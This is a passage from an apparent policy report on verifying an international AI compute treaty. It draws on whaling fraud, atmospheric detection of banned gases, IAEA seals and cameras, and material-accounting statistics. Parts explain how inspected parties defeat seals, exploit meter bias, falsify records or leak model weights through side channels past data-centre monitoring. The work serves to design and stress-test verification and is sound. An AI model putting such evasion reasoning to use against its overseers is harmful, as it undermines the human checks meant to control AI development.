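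Still, the observers made a difference. Ivashchenko and Clapham date the end of large-scale unrestricted catching to 1972. Earlier access, even if no better, would have saved a great many whales.

### What the false figures did to other people's models

False reports did their clearest damage to sperm whales in the North Pacific. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of females below the legal length but reported them as males. The IWC concluded from the data that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females. Females were already the depleted sex, so the false data had led the IWC to adopt a harmful rule.

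Population estimates also went wrong. One way to estimate a whale population is to watch how quickly hunting gets harder. Suppose whalers report killing 10,000 whales from a population while the catch per day at sea falls by half. Ignoring births and natural deaths, a scientist would infer that half the whales were gone, so there had been 20,000 and 10,000 remained. If the whalers really killed 18,000, there had been 36,000 and 18,000 remained. Anyone who then tried to restore the population to its original size would be aiming at little more than half of it. (These numbers are invented, and the real assessments were more elaborate, but they needed the catches too.)

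Three scientists appointed by the IWC in the early 1960s noticed that the Soviet data looked wrong. Catch per unit of effort and average length were falling steadily in other countries' data, but the Soviet figures were "all over the place", as one of the three, Sidney Holt, later put it. A Soviet fleet captain advised him not to waste too much time on them. The group left out most of the Soviet catch and effort data and analysed the rest, which was sensible but could not account for the unreported whales. In 1963 the IWC noted a very sharp rise in humpback deaths south of Australia that the reported catches did not explain. Shore stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand had run out of whales and closed.

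Ivashchenko and Clapham write that uncertainty about the true catches greatly compromised later IWC assessments of some populations, and the false figures stayed in the official data until the 1990s at the earliest. The Soviet Union falsified the figures to hide its catches, and there is no sign that it set out to mislead modellers. A state that deliberately shaped the data a monitoring model learns from could presumably do more damage.

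Researchers later used the true Soviet figures to check other countries' reports. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko took verified lengths from one Soviet fleet, which had killed 5,536 female sperm whales in the Southern Hemisphere before observers arrived. Only 153 of them, or 2.8%, were long enough to be legal. Compared with these figures, the lengths Japan reported for the same period were not believable. The IWC's own scientists had noticed a cruder sign of false lengths in 1964, when they complained that very many whales in the reports measured exactly the minimum length or slightly more.

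### Other clues, and meat in the market

Outsiders had better clues than odd statistics. Biologists used to fire numbered metal tags into whales so that whalers would return them with a record of the catch. Soviet fleets returned two tags that had been fired into humpbacks, but reported finding one in a sperm whale and the other in a fin whale. This was close to a positive control, because the biologists already knew the species. Another clue was that the Soviet Union agreed to take no more than 20% of the Antarctic limit from 1959 to 1962, which its two existing fleets could easily catch, yet doubled the number of fleets to four over the same period. Other countries seem to have attributed this to the oddities of a planned economy.

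Norwegian whaling companies openly discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960. Nobody raised it formally at the IWC, partly because they feared the Soviet Union would walk out, and the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Unwillingness to act on evidence was at least as much of a problem in this case as a lack of evidence.

DNA testing later let outsiders check on whaling without putting anyone aboard a ship. Researchers buy whale meat in shops, sequence its DNA and compare it with the DNA of known species. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, such surveys in Japan and South Korea, by the geneticist Scott Baker and colleagues among others, have consistently found meat from illegally taken species.

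DNA profiles can also distinguish individual whales, so researchers can estimate how many are on sale. Suppose one survey identifies 100 different whales, a second also identifies 100, and 20 whales appear in both. The first survey then seems to have found about a fifth of the whales on the market, so the total is around 100 × 100 ÷ 20 = 500. If the government had declared 250, the other 250 would need explaining. The estimate assumes that every whale is equally likely to turn up in each survey, and it covers only meat that reaches the shops. Japan and Norway keep DNA registers of legally caught whales. Outsiders with access could use them to trace each piece of meat, but in 2007 both countries were refusing independent oversight of the registers.

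### How air samples reveal emissions

Manufacturers once widely used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, required all countries to stop producing it for such uses by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it. Sunlight high in the atmosphere breaks it down, but a molecule lasts about 50 years on average, so winds have time to spread the gas around the planet.

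Because of that mixing, a handful of remote stations can measure the total. The calculation is a balance:

emissions = (amount in the air ÷ lifetime) + yearly change in the amount.

Between 2002 and 2012 the air held roughly 250 parts per trillion of CFC-11. Each part per trillion weighs about 24 gigagrams (24,000 tonnes), so the total was about 6,000 gigagrams. CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 57.5 years, so about 6,000 ÷ 57.5 = 104 gigagrams disappeared each year. But the concentration fell by only 2.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 50 gigagrams, so emissions must have replaced the other 54.

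The estimate depends heavily on the assumed lifetime, as *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* also notes. With a lifetime of 50 years instead of 57.5, the same measurements would imply 70 gigagrams. But an error in the lifetime would be much the same every year, so a change in emissions is easier to establish than their level.

To find where a gas comes from, researchers use stations closer to the source. For each air sample, a computer model traces the air backwards along the recorded winds, typically for some weeks, and maps the ground it passed over. One sample narrows the source only to a broad area. With many samples from different wind directions, researchers can look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces the measurements.

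### CFC-11: from a slower decline to eastern China

After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 fell only about half as fast as before. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that emissions had risen from 54 ± 3 gigagrams a year to 67 ± 3 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13 ± 5. Countries had reported production close to zero since 2006.

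Shifting winds in the upper atmosphere could have caused some of the change, because they affect how quickly CFC-11 reaches the height where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues ran detailed atmospheric models and found that this might explain up to half of the apparent increase. Two other observations pointed to real emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which suggested a northern source. And in autumn, when air from Asia reaches the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 now rose and fell together with industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, which it had not done before 2013.

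Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Leaks from old foam and equipment, the obvious innocent explanation, could have produced the measured emissions only if the share of the gas escaping each year had doubled in fifteen years, which the researchers thought improbable.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to trace much of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers put the rise there at around 7 gigagrams a year in 2014–2017, or about half of the global increase, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and neighbouring provinces. The source of the rest of the increase remained unidentified.

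Air samples could not show which factories were responsible, or even which industry. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, investigated on the ground in 2018. Its report and one by the New York Times suggested that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites, according to the University of Bristol (2019).

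The emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimated the region's emissions at 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, back at or below their level before 2013. Global emissions dropped by 18 ± 6 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52 ± 10. Inside Climate News, in *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*, credits the studies and investigations with prompting the Chinese crackdown. It probably helped that China could blame rogue manufacturers. None of the measurements is evidence that the government knew about the production, and a government that had ordered it would have had less reason to stop it.

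### HFC-23: reported destruction and measured emissions

HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. Factories can burn it off, and since 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required them to do so as far as practicable. China reported destroying 45% of the HFC-23 from its HCFC-22 plants in 2015 and 99.8% in 2018. Stanley, Say and colleagues calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that Chinese and Indian measures should have cut global emissions by 87% between 2014 and 2017, but emissions rose.

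The gap persisted in 2021, when countries reported HFC-23 emissions totalling 2.8 gigagrams but air measurements implied 15.5 ± 0.8, according to *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024). Uncertainty about the gas's lifetime has little effect on this estimate, because HFC-23 survives for 228 years on average and nearly everything that factories emit is still in the air to be measured.

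Adam and colleagues checked whether the gap could be explained without false reporting. They added other industrial processes that produce HFC-23, using the highest published rates, and the small amounts that may form in the air. This raised the expected total to only 4.6 gigagrams, leaving nearly 11 unexplained. In eastern China, emissions averaged 5.1 ± 0.6 gigagrams a year in 2021–2023, against 5.8 ± 0.6 in 2015, although the share of its HFC-23 that China reported destroying had risen from 45% to 99.8% by 2018. Adam and colleagues think it more likely that the destruction did not happen as reported, but they cannot rule out that the published rates for other processes are badly wrong.

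Eastern China accounts for only about a third of the discrepancy. Most of the rest comes from places that no station monitors well, possibly including Russia and India. India reported zero emissions in 2021 and 2022, but nobody outside the country can verify this. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes the same problem with another controlled gas. Global emissions rose, but the regions with adequate monitoring produced only about 30% of them, so the measurements could not show where the increase came from. After the CFC-11 case, the parties to the Montreal Protocol began extending measurements to more regions, according to the University of Bristol (2021).

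### Whether computing is more like a gas or a whale

A long-lived gas spreads beyond the host state's borders, where other countries can collect air samples that the host state cannot alter. A dead whale leaves no such trace in the sea, which is why the false whaling reports lasted so long. Computing resembles both cases in some ways.

A data centre's electricity use and waste heat are the features that most resemble gas emissions. A 100-megawatt data centre must give off heat, and other states can see its cooling equipment from space. But heat disperses within hours and does not build up anywhere in a form that would reveal the world's total. Permitted and prohibited work also produce the same heat. CFC-11 emissions were unusually easy to interpret because by 2012 there was hardly any legal reason to make the chemical. Carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical, is a closer comparison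 because factories may still use it as a raw material. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports emissions of 7.6 ± 1.7 gigagrams a year, but that figure alone does not separate legal from illegal activity.

The training run is more like the whale catch. It takes place on the host state's equipment, and the operator's logs are the main record of it. The finished model is a file, which staff could hide even faster than a crew could butcher a whale. The equivalent of buying whale meat would be testing the models a country releases to see whether its declared computing could have produced them. This test would be rough at best, and a state could avoid it by not releasing the model.

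Like the Soviet whaling fleets, chips are a large investment that is hard to explain if the declared work would occupy only half of them. The Soviet case suggests asking about spare capacity early and giving every party a formal way to do so.

The ozone case is a limited precedent for AI monitoring, mainly because detection was slow. CFC-11 emissions rose after 2012, but the first study appeared in 2018 because scientists needed several years of data to distinguish new production from natural variation. The discovery still came early enough to stop the illegal foam production because it had continued throughout that period. A prohibited training run of 29 days would have ended years before a similarly slow investigation detected it.

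## How seals, cameras and unattended instruments have fared in the field

To catch a month-long training run in time, inspectors would need equipment inside the data centre that keeps working after they leave. Nuclear inspectors have depended on such equipment for decades. If an inspector measures the uranium in a container and seals the lid, and the seal is still intact a year later, nobody has to measure the uranium again. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

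The IAEA reports that it verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023. For 2022, it reports 25,600 seals, 1,414 cameras and 159 facilities monitored remotely. The seal figures include only seals that inspectors checked during the year.

### How a seal reveals an opening

A tamper-indicating seal is meant only to show inspectors whether someone has opened it. Anyone with wire cutters can open one.

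The IAEA has used the metal cap seal since the 1960s. *Small device big effect*, published by the agency, describes it as a copper and brass capsule no larger than a coin. The inspector runs a stranded wire through the lid or hatch, brings the ends together in the base of the seal and snaps on a cap. The inner surfaces carry unique markings, which the agency records before it issues the seal, according to an older IAEA bulletin. On the next visit the inspector checks the wire and container for damage, cuts the wire and sends the seal to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record. This comparison can reveal a substitute seal, but only after the seal reaches headquarters.

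Partly for that reason, the agency wanted a replacement. Nuclear Engineering International lists the goals as better tamper indication, better unique identifiers and on-site verification. The replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, has an aluminium and polycarbonate body with a unique etched pattern, and inspectors check the seal on site with a handheld reader. Enders, Baird and colleagues also expected on-site checks to make inspectors' work more timely (*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, 2021). In mid-2025 the new seal was still gradually replacing the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

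Fibre-optic seals have a loop of optical fibre instead of wire. In one passive type, the loop is a bundle of plastic fibres, and closing the seal severs some of them at random. Light shone into the bundle then produces a pattern of bright and dark dots unique to each seal. The inspector photographs the pattern when the seal is fitted and again on each later visit.

An electronic seal sends light pulses through a fibre loop and records the time of every interruption, so inspectors can see when somebody opened a container and how long it stayed open. Authorised people can open and close the seal repeatedly. The agency's newest model was in use at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025.

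The difference between passive and electronic seals would matter a great deal for an AI treaty. If inspectors visit a data centre every 90 days and an operator breaks a passive seal on a random day between visits, the inspectors will find the break 45 days later on average, by which time a 29-day training run could be over. An electronic seal that reports remotely could alert them the same day.

### Cameras and instruments that work alone

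The agency's surveillance cameras take pictures at set intervals or when something moves. Current models have optical fibres running through the walls of their housings, so cutting into the camera interrupts the light. Batteries keep them recording through a power cut, and they digitally sign their images to show which device took them. Inspectors also put ordinary seals on monitoring equipment, including cameras.

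Other unattended sensors, which record with no inspector present, measure radiation. A detector beside a doorway or a storage pond can register used fuel passing by, and inspectors compare the times with the operator's declared movements. An enrichment monitor, of the kind the agency used at Iran's Natanz plant from 2016, does something more ambitious. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so their number depends on how much of it is in the pipe. Pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of gas. The enrichment is then proportional to

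gamma-ray count × temperature ÷ pressure.

If the count rises twelvefold while temperature and pressure stay the same, gas that was enriched to 5% is now enriched to 60%. No device that inspectors could attach to a power cable distinguishes training from inference as directly.

Many of these instruments send their data to Vienna or a regional office. This saves inspectors the trip and gives early warning of failing equipment. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access, the IAEA says remote data, unattended monitors and surveillance have played a vital part in preserving continuity of knowledge.

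The same report puts the availability of cameras, electronic seals and unattended systems above 99.9%, which by the agency's definition means fewer than one system failure per thousand uses. That is impressive for equipment that spends years in hot, wet or radioactive places, but the figure measures only breakdowns, so a camera that someone had successfully spoofed would still count as available.

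By mid-2025 the agency had authorised deep-learning software to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and had validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software saves inspectors substantial time. This software is probably the closest thing in routine treaty use to the monitoring models an AI inspectorate would need.

Host states also help provide the monitoring equipment. National and regional authorities supplied cameras and other hardware for joint use with the agency, and helped develop software for reviewing the data. Sharing equipment saves money and works well enough with cooperative governments. An AI inspectorate dealing with a state it suspected of cheating would want to know who had built and maintained each part.

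### What independent testers found

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, that tested seals by trying to open and reclose them without detection by the usual inspection. In 1997 the team reported on 94 designs, both passive and electronic, made by companies or the US government. It had learned to defeat all 94 quickly with cheap, low-tech methods, and more expensive seals were not reliably harder to defeat. Later work covered more than 200 designs, with much the same result.

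This is a problem for anyone who relies on a seal alone. But the team also thought that small, inexpensive changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would improve them dramatically. A seal's effectiveness depends on careful inspection, because a quick look at an unbroken wire can miss tampering.

Some of the agency's practices reduce the opportunity to cheat. Recording each seal's identity makes it harder to substitute another, and cameras may also cover the same container. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* describes a further rule, under which operators may either apply seals or remove them, but not both. This rule is becoming awkward because Sweden's planned repository for used fuel will need somebody to seal casks, and somebody to check and remove the seals, roughly every day for decades.

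Tampering is also harder to hide when a state has to defeat many seals. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to do this undetected on a large share of the AI chips in a data centre. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of leaving a trace that inspectors find, a state that tampers with 100 seals has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 87%, of being caught at least once.

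That calculation favours the inspectors because it treats the attempts as independent. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, notes that an attacker can practise in secret on replicas and use only methods that have worked reliably. A method that leaves no trace on one seal may therefore leave none on a hundred. Inspectors can counter this by changing seal designs and mixing types, so that a state has to defeat several kinds at once.

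### North Korea, December 2002

Under its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon. With seals, cameras and a few resident inspectors, the IAEA confirmed that they stayed frozen. The most important items were about 8,000 used fuel rods, which sat in a storage pond and contained enough plutonium for several weapons.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea asked the agency to remove its equipment. When the agency did not, North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras over a few days just before Christmas. The government then ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December.

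The monitoring had worked as designed. Other governments knew within days that North Korea had acted deliberately, but they did not manage to stop it. In 2003 the country announced that it had reprocessed all the rods, and outside estimates put the yield at about 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium.

Inspectors came back in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. Since then, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* explains, outsiders have had to rely on satellite images, traces of radioactive gas and the seismic waves from tests. These methods can show that a reactor is running or that a bomb has exploded, but not how much plutonium is in each building, which the seals on the pond had made routine to determine.

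### Iran since 2021

Iran withdrew in stages from the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It stopped applying the measures in February 2021, but a temporary arrangement kept the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras running at places such as centrifuge workshops. Iran kept the recordings and said it would hand them over if the deal was restored. An attack on a workshop at Karaj that June destroyed one camera, and the agency never received that camera's recording.

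In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran over the undeclared uranium traces described earlier, and Iran removed 27 cameras but left those that its basic safeguards agreement required. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported that the agency began to reinstall some after a new understanding in 2023. Inspectors still did not get the recordings.

The main loss was the agency's count of Iran's centrifuges. The agency could still count the machines in the declared enrichment halls, but it no longer knew how many others the workshops had made, and a state would need those others for a secret plant. This uncertainty can grow quickly. If the workshops could produce up to 200 centrifuges a month, a made-up figure, then by June 2025, after 52 months without access, Iran might have had anywhere from zero to 10,400 that no inspector had ever seen.

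Nothing could fully close that gap. The withheld recordings would cover only the period before June 2022, except for those from the few cameras reinstalled later. Iran could supply production records, but it would have written them itself. Purchases of special steel and carbon fibre might narrow the range of estimates, as growth-media imports did in Iraq, but they would not give a count. The agency eventually told its board that it could not restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production.

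War then caused the IAEA to lose track of Iran's uranium inventory as well. Inspectors left after the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA (2025) said they were back at many of the undamaged facilities by November, but new American and Israeli attacks stopped inspections again on 28 February 2026. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors had since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, on 1–3 June, and Iran had told them nothing about the status of its other declared facilities.

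Before the attacks, inspectors had verified 432.9 of Iran's estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Satellite images from early 2026 show regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but they cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

If inspectors return, they can weigh and analyse whatever uranium Iran shows them. With intact seals they could have accepted most of the old measurements, but now they would have to measure everything again. The seals and cameras were also meant to prevent doubt about missing material. Without them, if the total came to 400 kilograms, inspectors would have to decide whether the shortfall was due to uranium under rubble, uranium in a hidden store, or a small error in the estimate.

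### Do seals force cheating into the open?

Defenders of seals usually concede that a skilled person can open one. They argue that the risk of discovery leaves a state with two choices, to comply or to break the seal openly. North Korea and Iran did break theirs openly, which seems to support the argument.

The North Korean and Iranian cases show that inspectors will notice a large, open breach, but they are very little evidence that inspectors would notice a small, careful one. Neither state was trying to keep the removal of monitoring equipment secret. North Korea was in a public confrontation and wanted Washington to notice. Iran announced the camera removals as retaliation and used access to bargain. At Yongbyon, defeating the seals would not have been enough to hide the breach, since the operators also had to move thousands of radioactive rods past cameras with inspectors living nearby.

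Successful secret tampering would not appear in the record. If a state had opened a container and resealed it perfectly, the agency would have counted that seal among the 26,000 it verified. The record could therefore be clean because nobody has tried to defeat the seals, because nobody can, or because somebody does so regularly without being detected.

To help separate these possibilities, the inspectorate could have its own testers tamper with some seals and mix them with untouched ones, without telling the checkers. If the checkers catch all of 59 planted seals, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of such cases, since a team with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). The result would cover only the kinds of tampering that the testers thought of. Kimpson applied the same positive control to monitoring models,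 with the same weakness.

A broken seal does not prove tampering, because seals also break through rust and careless handling. If one seal in a thousand broke this way, an agency checking 26,000 a year would have 26 to explain. Cankaya worries about the same problem in AI monitoring. Deterrence suffers if a state can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but an agreement will not survive if the other side treats every fault as a violation. He wants the parties to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate them.

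### Sealing a data centre

A nuclear cask can stay shut for years, but a sealed enclosure for AI chips is harder to design and use. The chips need a constant flow of air or liquid to remove heat, up to 1,200 watts per chip in Nvidia's B200, and technicians have to replace the ones that fail.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that record an intrusion from enclosures that respond to one. The first kind would be enough if inspectors only needed to know that nobody had modified the hardware. The second might sense a break in a conductive mesh around the chip and erase the chip's secret keys or permanently disable it. That would deter a state that no longer cared about discovery, such as North Korea in 2002, but every false alarm would also do damage, possibly destroying the chip.

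An enclosure could surround one chip, a rack or the whole building. Larger enclosures are quicker to develop because they need less integration with each chip model, but operators would have to open them more often. If 0.5% of chips need physical replacement each month, a unit of eight racks with 72 chips each (576 chips) has a 94% chance (1 − 0.995⁵⁷⁶) of needing at least one replacement in a month. A site with 100,000 chips would have about 174 such units, and operators would have to open about 164 of them every month, or more than five a day. The site would then face the Swedish repository's staffing problem. Spare chips inside each unit would reduce the number of openings, since operators could leave some failed chips in place.

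Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise even the best enclosures now available, though at an unknown cost per device. Cankaya also doubts that full protection against a highly capable attacker will arrive soon, if ever, and treats seals as a useful extra layer. His design therefore starts with a guarded building. The inspectorate would continuously monitor the perimeter, who enters, which devices they touch and the cables of its own instruments, and would inspect a random sample of other components.

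The most detailed plan for securing the data center room is MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). It assumes that inspectors are recording traffic on the network cables and describes how to stop an operator from sending data by other routes. A sheet-metal enclosure would surround each group of eight racks, with filters on the power cables and sensors to detect signals that should not be there. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if anyone drilled up through the floor. Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections would protect the equipment.

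The plan aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, which is too slow to be of much use, rather than to block every leak. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits, so copying it out at 5 kilobits per second would take 112 million seconds, or about three and a half years. But a large model is only one of the things worth hiding, and a short text message needs very little bandwidth.

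MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. For the site with 100,000 chips, the parts would cost $6 million to $26 million, compared with roughly $5.6 billion for the hardware. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a total cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%. The parts alone would stay below 1%, but MIRI's estimate excludes guards and inspections. Converters on the optical links could also add a single-digit percentage of the servers' cost for groups that take part in the largest training runs.

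Surprise inspections could be the expensive part. Inspectors would open some servers, X-ray components to compare them with a known good example and take a few racks apart completely. If a fraction p of the racks contains hidden hardware, and an inspection always finds it, then checking n racks at random finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a tenth of the racks have been altered, inspecting ten racks gives a 65% chance of detection. If only one in a hundred has been altered, the chance falls to 10%. Raising the chance to 99% when a tenth are altered requires inspecting 44 racks, and destroying that many would cost $176 million, far more than all the enclosures. Most inspections would presumably stop short of destroying the rack, and so would miss better-hidden devices. MIRI is unsure whether complete teardowns would favour the inspector or the cheat.

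None of this equipment exists as a working system for AI. The MIRI plan is based on three weeks of research, and it recommends that prospective parties build a prototype and attack it before they trust the design. Its cost range is wide largely because manufacturers make the power filters mostly to order, so their bulk price is unknown. Petrie and Aarne wanted their hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in 2025 they still listed a tamper-evident enclosure as a project to start.

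## The statistics of checking declarations against measurements

Readings from a meter on the supply cable of the 100-megawatt data centre would never exactly match the operator's declaration, even if the operator were honest, because every measurement has error. An inspectorate therefore needs a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to be explained by measurement error. Nuclear inspectors have used such rules for decades, and most of the mathematics also applies to electricity and computing.

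### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they have to measure plutonium in powder or liquid. At each stocktaking they compare what a plant should contain, according to its records, with what it does contain. They call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 200 kilograms of material, receives 500, ships 480 and finds 215 at the end, it has 5 kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF). The US Department of Energy says MUF should be zero at sites that handle only countable items, but that some is normal at sites that process material in bulk.

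Whether a gap of 5 kilograms is significant depends on σ, the standard error of the whole balance, which combines the errors of its four terms. The IAEA typically treats a gap as significant if it exceeds two or three times σ. If σ is 2.4 kilograms, a 5-kilogram gap would trigger an alarm at the two-σ threshold of 4.8 kilograms but not at the three-σ threshold of 7.2 kilograms.

For a one-sided test, which looks only for losses, the chance of detecting a loss of size M is

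detection probability = Φ(M ÷ σ − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and z sets the false-alarm rate. Accepting false alarms 5% of the time makes z = 1.645. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, give the example of detecting a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium 95% of the time with 5% false alarms. This requires the loss to be 3.3 times the standard error, so σ can be at most 2.4 kilograms. At a plant with a σ of 10 kilograms, inspectors would detect the same loss only 20% of the time. Shorter accounting periods help because less material passes through in each, and large plants draw up a balance every 10 to 30 days.

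### Three hidden megawatts

The balance is simpler for electricity, since a data centre stores very little of it. The inspectorate measures the power going in and subtracts what the declared work and the cooling should need. Suppose its meter has a standard error of 0.5 megawatts and its estimate of the declared work has a standard error of 1 megawatt. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

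σ = √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12 megawatts.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm sounds when more than 1.645 × 1.12 = 1.84 megawatts are unaccounted for. If the operator is hiding 3 megawatts of work, the detection probability is Φ(3 ÷ 1.12 − 1.645) = Φ(1.04), or about 85%. A diversion of 10 megawatts, a tenth of the site's power, would almost certainly trigger the alarm. A 10²⁶-operation training run would take more than two and a half years on 3 megawatts, so this accounting would be precise enough for the treaty.

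With a 5% false-alarm rate and one balance a month, an honest site has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The IAEA gives 1% as a typical rate, which would reduce the yearly chance of a false alarm to 11%, but the chance of detecting 3 megawatts in any one month would fall to 64%. Over three monthly balances, the chance of detection would rise back to 95% if their errors were independent, which they often are not.

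### The difference statistic

An operator who removes plutonium can leave the books alone and hope that measurement error explains the gap, or can falsify the books so that they balance. To detect falsification, inspectors re-measure a random sample of items and calculate the difference statistic,

D = N × (average of declared value − inspector's value),

where N is the total number of items. D estimates how much the operator has overstated across the whole stock. Inspectors can also correct the operator's MUF by D to get their own estimate of the loss. One complication, according to *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos, is that falsification itself widens the spread of these statistics, because a sample may happen to contain many false items or none.

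At the data centre, the operator could hide 3 megawatts by overstating the power that its declared work needs. Suppose it spreads the overstatement evenly over the site's 174 units of eight racks, declaring 575 kilowatts for each instead of the 558 or so that the work needs. The inspectorate checks 30 units, and each check has a random error of 5%, or 29 kilowatts. A gap of 17 kilowatts in one unit would not look suspicious, but averaging 30 checks reduces the error to about 5 kilowatts per unit, or 0.9 megawatts for the site. D comes to about 3 megawatts, 3.3 times its standard error, so the inspectorate has a 95% chance of detecting the overstatement.

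This works only because random errors are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the inspectorate's instrument always reads 1% too high, so does the average of its readings. For measurements whose errors do not grow with the size of the item, Burr and colleagues give the standard error of D as

σ(D) = N × √(σ_R² ÷ n + σ_S²).

Here σ_R is the random error of one comparison, σ_S is the systematic error that all comparisons share, and n is the number of items checked. Checking more items reduces only the random part. In the data-centre example, adding a systematic error of 1% cuts the detection probability from 95% to 72%. Checking all 174 units instead of 30 would raise it only to 88%.

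Inspectors can find part of a constant bias by measuring something whose true value they know, such as a calibrated electrical load. Some bias usually remains, and an operator who discovers that a meter reads half a megawatt low can use an undeclared half megawatt indefinitely.

Inspectors also have to estimate how large the errors are, usually from comparisons made at earlier inspections. Burr and colleagues find that four such comparisons, two from each of two inspections, are too few for a reliable estimate. An operator planning to cheat later would have a reason to be sloppy in the early years, since more scatter in its figures would lead inspectors to tolerate larger gaps between declarations and measurements.

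### Checking a sample of records

An operator could instead falsify a few records completely. The formula for finding altered racks applies here too. If 5% of the records in a log are false, an inspector who checks 60 at random has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ chance, or about 95%, of picking at least one false record.

The size of the log hardly matters. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/F)),

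where N is the number of records, F the number of false ones, and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. For 10,000 records with 500 false ones and β = 0.05, n is 60. It is also 60 for a million records with 50,000 false ones. The agency's common target levels of detection are 90%, 50% and 20%, which would require checking 46, 14 and 5 of the 10,000 records.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends heavily on how many records are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 are false, the inspector has to check 2,589 to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The IAEA therefore starts from the amount of material it wants to protect and works out how few false items could conceal its loss. Small records of equal size are better for the inspectorate. If each record at the data centre covered the same number of chip-hours, hiding a tenth of the site's work would require falsifying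 a tenth of the records, and 30 checks would be enough. If one record could cover 10,000 chips for a month, a single false record might be enough to hide the work.

The calculation also assumes that an inspector who picks a false record recognises it. If the check exposes only half of the false records, 60 checks catch an operator who falsifies 5% of them 78% of the time rather than 95%. Measurement error can reduce the chance of detection much further. In one of Burr and colleagues' examples, the operator falsifies 40 of 200 items and inspectors check 30. Comparing items one at a time detects the fraud 6% of the time, and the difference statistic detects it 14% of the time.

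### Why the host state's own figures can always balance

All these tests compare the host state's figures with something the inspectorate knows independently. If the host state supplies every term in the balance, it can hide any diversion.

Let the true opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock be B, R, S and E, and suppose the state has diverted an amount M. Then B + R − S − E = M. The state reports a closing stock of E + M, and the balance becomes

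B + R − S − (E + M) = 0,

whatever the size of M. An exact zero every month would look odd, so the state adds random errors of the usual size. Its reported balance now has the same probability distribution as that of an honest state, so any test that raises false alarms on 5% of honest balances also raises the alarm on just 5% of fraudulent ones. If the state imitates every other reported figure equally well, neither more data nor a better monitoring model will help.

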